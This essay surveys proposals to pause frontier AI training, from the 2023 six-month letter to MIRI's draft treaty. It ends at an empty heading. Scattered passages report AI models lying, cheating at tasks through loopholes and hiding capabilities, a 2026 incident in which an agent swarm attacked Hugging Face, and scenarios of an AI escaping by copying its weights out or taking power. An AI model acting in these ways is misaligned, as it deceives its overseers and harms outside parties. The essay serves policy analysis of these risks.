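# Staged pauses in frontier AI training, compared with a full moratorium

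## What a training pause stops, and how proposals differ

A training pause is a halt to building new AI models above some level of power. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies make them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). People who want a pause think these companies are making models more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control them, but they disagree about when to stop and for how long. Some want a full moratorium, which would immediately halt all training above a set line, with no fixed end date. Others want a staged pause, in which companies keep training until a model reaches a defined milestone, then stop until they have met stated safety conditions. Still others would rather slow development than stop it, and some people object to any pause.

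An AI company does several things with a model, usually at the same time, and halting one of them leaves the others running. Every proposal to pause "training" has to deal with this.

### How a company makes and uses a frontier model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a huge body of data, mostly text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve these predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

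The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the task is to fix a bug, for example, the score can be whether the repaired program passes its tests.

The company's own staff then use the model, often before the public can. This is called internal deployment, and at an AI company much of that use goes toward building the next model. The last step is release, when the company sells access to the finished model. Its computers run the model to answer customers' requests, which engineers call inference.

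Each model goes through the stages in order, but a company may be pretraining one model while it runs reinforcement learning on a second and sells a third.

### What each halt leaves running

A company that stops pretraining starts no new generation of models, but it can still apply reinforcement learning to models it has already pretrained, which can make them considerably more capable. It can also keep using its models internally and selling them. Anthropic's decisions of November 2026 show that these stages can be restricted separately. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that the company moved the start of its next training run from November to January, and made separate decisions to postpone the release of some advanced models and to limit the internal use of another. Smaller research projects continued.

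Halting reinforcement learning stops the stage in which recent models have learned much of their skill at long tasks. Whether it stops much else depends on how many models the halt covers, because a halt on one model mostly moves the work to others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and then, on 7 August, placed tighter security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the amount going to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had held roughly a quarter of the total beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

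A halt to internal deployment is a more unusual idea with a recent motive, which is to keep the newest model from helping to build its successor. Staff could not use that model, but people would still do research, training runs would continue and customers would keep their service. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, with an exemption for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft policies from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a much longer delay, under which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

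Halting release keeps a model away from customers, including any criminals among them, but the company can still use the model itself. This matters more than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a research nonprofit that Anthropic gave access to its internal data, concerns a speed-up in the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the models behind the speed-up were unreleased. A ban on releases alone would not have stopped Anthropic from using them.

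In the reverse case, all frontier training stops, but release continues and existing models stay on sale. This is what most people have in mind when they hear "pause". AI Futures Project proposes to enforce such a halt by requiring companies to use all of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training while letting the companies keep earning. The group concedes that the halt would be incomplete, because a company could generate training data early and store it until the pause ends, and its engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

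### Five terms

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate it from FLOPS, with a capital S, which is the speed of the hardware in operations per second. Two figures that they take from regulatory proposals show the relation. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would need 10⁵ seconds, a little under 28 hours, to reach a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations:

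10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁵ seconds

Real clusters run below their top speed, so the true time would be longer. Compute appeals to regulators because a company can calculate it before a run begins. But compute is only an input. As training methods improve, the same amount produces a more capable model, so a fixed ceiling permits more capability than its designers intended.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, testers might build a mock corporate network and see whether the model can break in without human help. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra came from this kind of finding: preliminary evidence that the model might have what the company's safety rules class as critical cyber capabilities. Because evaluations cover only the dangers that testers thought of, Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them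 as the main trigger for a pause and would instead use them to adjust a compute limit over time.

*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. A tester might pose as a chemistry teacher to get instructions that the model should refuse to give. Testers can also target the systems around the model. During its summer pause, OpenAI red-teamed its research environments, the closed systems in which its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) train. People often run evaluations and red teaming together, but the two test different things. A model may be able to help with an attack but have safeguards that prevent it from doing so, and a regulator deciding whether work may resume would want results from both.

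A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a coding agent that a company wants to use in-house, the claim might be that the agent cannot copy the company's model weights to an outside computer. The evidence might be that the agent has no internet connection, that a second system checks every command, and that a red team tried for two weeks and failed to get past either barrier. Critics can challenge each piece of evidence separately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company now writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise a model's capability meaningfully, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Older company safety rules dealt mainly with the release of finished models.

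*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In the pure case, a model would devise and test a better training method, then use it to train a successor that repeats the process, all without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for this fully autonomous case, which Anthropic says it has not reached and is not inevitable. Many safety researchers fear the process because each round could shorten the next, until AI capabilities outpaced anyone's ability to control them. The usual name for this outcome is an "intelligence explosion" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports the hope that automated researchers might produce a breakthrough in safety.

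### Three questions for any proposal

Anyone who proposes a pause has to settle what to halt, what starts the halt, and what ends it. The start can be now, or it can be a trigger, meaning a measured event such as a test result. The end can be a date or a condition, and some proposals have no stated end at all. Four proposals, sorted by their answers, look like this:

| Proposal | What halts | What starts the halt | What ends it |
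|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Now | A date, at least six months later |
| Staged pause | Training of the most capable models | A trigger: a capability or compute milestone | A condition: evaluations, red teaming and safeguards meet a stated standard |
| Full moratorium | All training above a set line | Now | A condition: strong reason to think it safe, with no date |
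| Pacing | Nothing outright; capability rises more slowly | Now, with no halt to trigger | Nothing stated; the rate depends on progress in safety |

The first row is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that drew more than 31,000 signatures. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time.

A recent example of a staged pause is OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for industry-wide limits, which would apply to OpenAI itself. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

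The Future of Life Institute published a well-known statement of the moratorium position in 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. They also want strong public support first, a condition that no laboratory test could satisfy.

Pacing is the loosest of the four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the term to mean a slower rise in capability, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Altman has said that it does not mean stopping. One version from AI Futures Project would have companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

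The labels people use for their proposals don't always match the table's categories. AI Futures Project counts a complete temporary pause among its options for pacing. Amodei writes in his second essay on the subject that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", a remark that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Yet Amodei would also let regulators block the training of any model that crosses a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. This halt has a trigger and an exit condition, so by the three questions it is a staged pause, whatever he calls it. It is incomplete, however, because he proposes no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI notes.

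"Full moratorium" misleads in a different way, because most proposals that go by the name would let much AI development continue. The 2023 letter did not call for a pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute, answering critics, said the pause covered only frontier runs by the largest developers. The "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, would halt training above a compute threshold and let smaller models go ahead. Lifland, who writes for AI Futures Project, goes further than most. He wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international agreement.

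A moratorium and a staged pause can share the same basic design, which bans training above a line and allows it below. They differ mainly in where the line falls and who or what can lift the ban. Supporters of a moratorium think the frontier has already reached the line, or is close enough that waiting for a test to confirm it would be reckless. Supporters of a staged pause put the line somewhere ahead and trust that someone will notice when a model reaches it. A staged pause could in principle end within weeks if the safeguards passed. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years.

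### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Waiting for a trigger is safer when the frontier moves slowly, but the companies' own reports suggest that it does not. OpenAI stated in September that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every one of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025.

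Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures progress directly. An hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, and over half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code rewards quantity over quality. People still choose the goals at both companies. What staff say about their own speed also warrants caution. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

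METR's November assessment is the nearest thing to an outside check. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. But the scores are Anthropic's, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details could show rival developers how to go faster.

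## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The argument over pausing reached a wide public in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its letter was dated 22 March but came out on the 28th, earlier than planned, because someone shared the embargoed text on social media. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Most signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

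### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. It suspected that the companies would privately welcome a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued. If the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly, the Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

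The institute supported its call by citing a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased training compute. The institute agreed and said that point had come.

During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, and outside experts would audit the results. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter's footnote cites a weaker standard as precedent, a principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is weaker because a system could meet it while leaving considerable doubt about its safety.

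Developers would also work with policymakers to establish new regulators, tracking of capable models and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, an auditing and certification system, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The institute also wanted bodies able to cope with the economic and political disruption it expected AI to cause.

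Because the halt covered only frontier training, companies could keep selling the systems they had released, and researchers could keep improving them. The institute wanted that research to focus on making existing models more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

### What it left open

Any plan for a pause has to specify what starts it, what it covers, and what ends it. The letter was clear only about the first, calling for the pause to begin at once. It was much less clear about the other two, and it made nobody in particular responsible for enforcement.

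The pause's scope depended on the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted on the first day that the letter did not define power. Two days later the institute suggested training compute as a proxy and said a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but did not propose a number. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could only have estimated where the line fell.

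Setting the limit at one company's product also had a competitive effect. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the halt would mainly affect OpenAI while other companies, many of which employed signatories, caught up. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, founded a competitor, xAI, that same year. The institute answered a similar worry about foreign rivals by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

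The pause had a time limit but no safety test for ending it. The letter did include something like a condition for resuming, which was that powerful systems should wait until "we are confident" that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. But the institute did not say whose confidence would count or what evidence would justify it. It also did not make the restart depend on finishing the protocols, so a laboratory could have waited six months, contributed nothing and resumed training without breaking any stated term. The institute conceded that the wider work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

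The historical precedent the institute cited had a better way of ending a pause. In the 1970s, biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, leading scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for carrying out others safely. According to the institute, those rules allowed the biologists to resume work. The AI letter also asked for rules, but it tied the end of the pause to the passage of time rather than to having the rules in place.

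The institute demanded verification but proposed no method for it, as Kahn also noted. Nor did it name a government, agency or law that would impose the fallback moratorium. Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who opposed the pause, wrote on Twitter that only governments could realistically enforce one. He thought it would be terrible policy for governments to halt technologies they didn't understand, and pointed to the good AI was already doing in education, healthcare and food.

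The letter's wording might have required little of OpenAI. In April, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). On 16 May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). A six-month pause from the letter's date would have ended on 22 September. If Altman was right about the company's plans, which nobody outside it could check, OpenAI could have complied with the pause on its next flagship model without changing anything. Google, meanwhile, kept building Gemini, its most powerful model to date.

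### Who signed, and why

The best figure for the number of signatures is 31,810, the institute's total in both May and August 2026. Kahn counted more than 1,100 on 29 March 2023, and about a week later a signatory writing in The Conversation repeated the institute's claim of some 50,000. By September 2023 the institute was giving a lower total of "more than 30,000". The drop is most likely due to verification, because the institute tightened its checks after people maliciously added names that did not belong there in the first days.

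Besides Bengio, Russell and Musk, the signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute admitted that not all signatories agreed with every line. The writer in The Conversation, who had left Google to study responsible AI development, signed because technology was changing faster than laws and institutions could adapt. The writer did not expect six months to solve everything, and thought the risk of being overtaken was small because most of the talent and hardware were in a handful of laboratories.

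### The objections at the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI, thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite, worldwide shutdown. He made this case in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in TIME the day after the letter came out. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he refused to sign because he believed the letter understated the danger.

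The four researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models cited in the letter's first footnote, thought the institute was worried about the wrong things. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023) on 31 March, they argued that speculation about "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from what AI companies are doing now. They listed the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought such language misleads people about responsibility, because it treats the software as an agent when its makers are to blame. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products generate. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according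 to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The researchers claimed that the letter addressed none of these existing harms, which is a little unfair. The institute had asked for liability rules and watermarking, and the researchers agreed about watermarking. The institute also replied that nobody has to choose between addressing present and future harms. But the researchers were right about the halt itself, which would not have changed any product already on sale.

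Altman made a related complaint. Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reported that he agreed with parts of the letter but found it "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said OpenAI was building things on top of GPT-4 that raised separate safety issues, which the letter left out. The company had just announced plugins, which let the model take actions on a user's behalf. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thought the letter fed AI hype, had the same feature in mind when he warned that existing models connected to the internet would make mistakes that cost people money or hurt them. So one of the industry's critics and the head of its leading company both thought a pause on training would miss an existing danger, and their concern did not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

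OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn's report appeared. An Anthropic spokesperson said only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. Altman and Dario Amodei declined to sign because it was still comparatively early, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

### What happened instead

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead" when the six months ended, but suggested that the organisers might be winning a longer argument over whether to slow down.

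Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, said he had never expected companies to stop. He told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". According to Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he mainly wanted people to be able to discuss slowing down without being called Luddites. If this was the real aim, the letter's vagueness matters less, because a document meant to start a conversation doesn't need a compute threshold. Still, Tegmark gave this account after the pause hadn't happened, and the letter reads as a request for one.

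Discussion of AI risk grew after the letter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman signed it, along with many other leading figures who had not signed the earlier letter. The statement did not call for a pause, so chief executives could sign it and still approve new training runs.

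Governments took up the subject too. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park that November, and the British and American governments set up institutes to test advanced models. Several companies wrote policies on when they would hold back a dangerous model.

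It is hard to know how much of the new attention to AI policy to credit to the letter, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed politicians anyway. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, gave it some of the credit in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*. In a statement for the institute that same week, however, he complained that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

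The institute's September recommendations included licences for deploying powerful systems, which developers would get only by proving that the systems were safe, secure and ethical. This proposal replaced the pause's fixed time limit with a condition, but the condition applied to deployment, not training. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence extended the idea of a condition to development.

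### How participants judge it now

By September 2026, some of the people who had declined to sign were calling for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay on pacing that month, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed it, according to Business Standard. Of the four executives, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Employees at AI companies had issued a letter about slowing down in July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

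Amodei still thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment (whether a model reliably does what its makers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

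The opposing view is that developers should slow down before such evidence exists. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argued for this on the letter's first anniversary (Future of Life Institute, 2024). He complained that even companies that take safety seriously keep experimenting until their experiments are plainly dangerous, and only then think about pausing. By then, he argued, the front wheels are already over the cliff. Some of the evidence that changed Amodei's mind did come from an experiment that had already become dangerous. During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei warns that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

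Restraint would also have been easier in 2023, at least by some measures. The institute could then say its request was aimed at "a very small pool of actors", and AI agents were not yet doing much of the companies' research. By 2026 there were more competitors to persuade, including xAI, and Anthropic was preparing for an expected IPO.

Amodei's argument is strong for laboratory research, since six months of studying GPT-4 would probably have revealed little about agents that hide what they are doing. But much of the work on the institute's list was institutional. Setting up a regulator, writing liability rules and training auditors don't require a dangerous model, so that work is a reasonable answer to his question about the extra time.

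It is unclear whether six months would have been enough. Governments had the same six months without a pause, while the public was alarmed and the subject was in the news, and Marcus could not find a new law at the end of them. A pause might have made governments act faster or reduced the pressure on them to act. The outside scrutiny that the institute wanted in 2023 resembles the first step in Amodei's plan of September 2026, which is to place independent evaluators inside each frontier company. If the companies had started when the institute asked, they would have had three years of practice by the time Amodei decided that it was urgent.

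## The case for a full moratorium

Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he wanted the halt to be worldwide and indefinite. The most detailed plans for such a halt come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where he works. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, and that November MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it. The campaign group PauseAI also wants a global halt, to be achieved by controlling computing power.

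Supporters of a full moratorium argue that nobody can make a superhuman system safe with present methods, that its first serious failure may be irreversible, and that nobody knows which training run will produce such a system. They conclude that training has to stop everywhere, while AI is still some way short of dangerous, until people understand how to continue safely.

### The argument

Automated training sets a frontier model's hundreds of billions of weights, and researchers can interpret only fragments of the result, so they cannot edit a model to give it a particular goal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a short conference version of the MIRI treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point to problems in models that companies already sell. Users can still trick these models into giving forbidden answers. The models also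 lie to users and cheat at tasks by exploiting loopholes, although their developers have tried to prevent both. If companies can't solve these problems, the argument goes, they are unlikely to solve the much harder ones in time.

These failures show that current training is unreliable, but not that developers will fail to fix it before superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues say they have not fully defended that claim. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident. They think superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

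The case for a treaty does not require extinction to be likely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt, because governments already take strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters, for example in nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which a minority of 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They also cite Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. But Amodei thinks stopping would be undesirable, so accepting a risk of this size does not always lead people to support a halt.

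The second step, irreversibility, separates superintelligence from AI's other dangers. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive a war or an engineered pandemic that AI had made possible, but might not survive a system capable of permanently taking power from humans. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that does not include their survival. Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems this powerful, so developers would have no chance to try again after a failure.

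I think this is the step on which the most depends.

Developers can learn from weaker models, as Amodei hopes, if those models fail first in the same ways that stronger ones will. But these earlier lessons may not help if the dangerous failures appear only once a model is strong enough to do lasting damage.

The third step in the argument is that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from a long record of known failures, which advanced AI lacks. Recursive self-improvement would make prediction even harder, and Scher and colleagues think it could produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years.

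The halt has to be global because a partial one would mostly change who builds more advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Why supporters distrust a staged pause

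A staged pause relies on someone noticing the milestone in time. Moratorium supporters doubt anyone will, because capability might jump between tests, or a model might hide what it can do. The MIRI research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that researchers have no general way to establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities.

Even an accurate test can come too late if it measures a finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, regulators must control its use as well as any further training, and Scher and colleagues expect this to require much more invasive monitoring. Delay also gives companies time to spread more chips around the world, and governments time to build secret facilities. Supporters of a staged pause can answer that developers should test models during training or set the trigger well below the dangerous level, though the second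 remedy requires at least a rough idea of where that level is.

Then there is the restart. When a staged pause ends, companies train a more capable model that nobody has tested, so to its critics each resumption is a fresh gamble. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every restart carried an independent 2 percent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in ten restarts would be:

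1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

The risk would vary from one restart to the next, because better safeguards could reduce it and more capable models could increase it. If a moratorium ever ended, training would restart then too. Supporters of a moratorium are betting that resuming after decades of research would be safer than resuming repeatedly after much shorter pauses.

### The draft treaty

Before MIRI drafted its treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" that no state would exceed and a separate "Danger Threshold" for regulation. MIRI's draft is much more elaborate, with fifteen articles. Its numbers are best guesses, according to the full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky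 and Soares's book, also cautions that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

**Purpose and definitions (Articles I and II).** Governments would agree not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction build it. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since no regulator could wait for proof that a system had this capability, the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

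**Institutions and training limits (Articles III and IV).** The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries might later join. A technical body under the council would run the system and could change the limits in an emergency for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve the change. The initial limits are:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
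| Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The 2023 letter would have let companies train models as powerful as GPT-4, while the treaty's ceiling is less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. People could keep using older models above the ceiling, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and cannot recall them. The separate limit on further training is meant to prevent anyone from making these models much more capable.

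The technical body could also halt an approved run if it saw worrying behaviour, and let it continue once it judged the run safe. The moratorium therefore includes a small staged pause for approved runs.

**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a monitored facility. They would register the type, number and location of the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Private owners could keep their chips.

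The cluster limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second under the draft's assumptions, so the time to reach the reporting threshold is:

10²² FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Reaching the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would find it much harder to break the ban.

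Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to their declared destination. At the monitored facilities, they could use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was doing banned training. If they couldn't confirm this, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Articles VIII and IX of the treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms weaken any compute limit. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that spread work across unmonitored sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. A ban would also apply to publishing, teaching and funding the research. National agencies would punish violations, and inspectors could interview researchers or track where they work.

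Restricting research goes well beyond halting training, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is "normally a bad idea". They consider it necessary because limiting computing power alone would leave research open as a route to superintelligence. Their closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produced it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

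Articles X to XII, on inspection and enforcement, would give whistleblowers legal protection and asylum. If the council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

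A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. Other governments could respond to a serious attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved, even in countries that had never signed. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The full draft spells this out because the threat of force is meant to deter violations.

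**Review and withdrawal (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body would test permitted models to see whether the limits needed to change, and members would hold a review conference every three years. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. MIRI's researchers found no close precedent for this requirement.

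### Introduction and costs

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. One path in the draft has five stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and promising not to use AI for first strikes on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels and warn each other about large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and in the fourth, they would bring the treaty into force. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.

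A staged introduction of a moratorium differs from a staged pause because companies could keep training frontier models through the first three stages, while governments prepared to stop them. This is dangerous by MIRI's own argument, since any of those runs might produce a dangerous model. MIRI's researchers accept the delay because the political will for a halt does not exist yet. MIRI suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change that quickly.

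In the meantime, Barnett and Scher make the more modest request that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to halt AI development worldwide, even if they have not decided to use it. Someone who favours a staged pause could support this too. Governments would still have to decide when to use the switch, and Barnett and Scher warn that "humanity loses" if they use it too late. MIRI's researchers see the same timing problem in triggers.

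Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the full treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American technological lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Centralising chips and monitoring researchers could also help an authoritarian government. They think the present course is worse in this respect, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. But the treaty's dangers would begin when governments started using its powers, whether or not superintelligence was close.

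### The 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, is much less detailed. It proposes a conditional prohibition, which would end when scientists and the public were satisfied rather than on a set date.

The statement would ban superintelligence itself, while the MIRI treaty would ban activities that might lead to it. A company could support the statement and keep training larger models, as long as it maintained that none of them would be superintelligent. The treaty would stop that company at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to implement the statement's prohibition, but signing the statement does not commit anyone to the draft's limits, research bans or use of force. A signatory could prefer a staged pause triggered somewhere below superintelligence without contradicting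 the statement.

The two also differ on who has to agree before development resumes. The statement gives the public a say, while the treaty would leave the decision to the governments on the executive council, which might or might not consult their citizens.

### How a long halt would end

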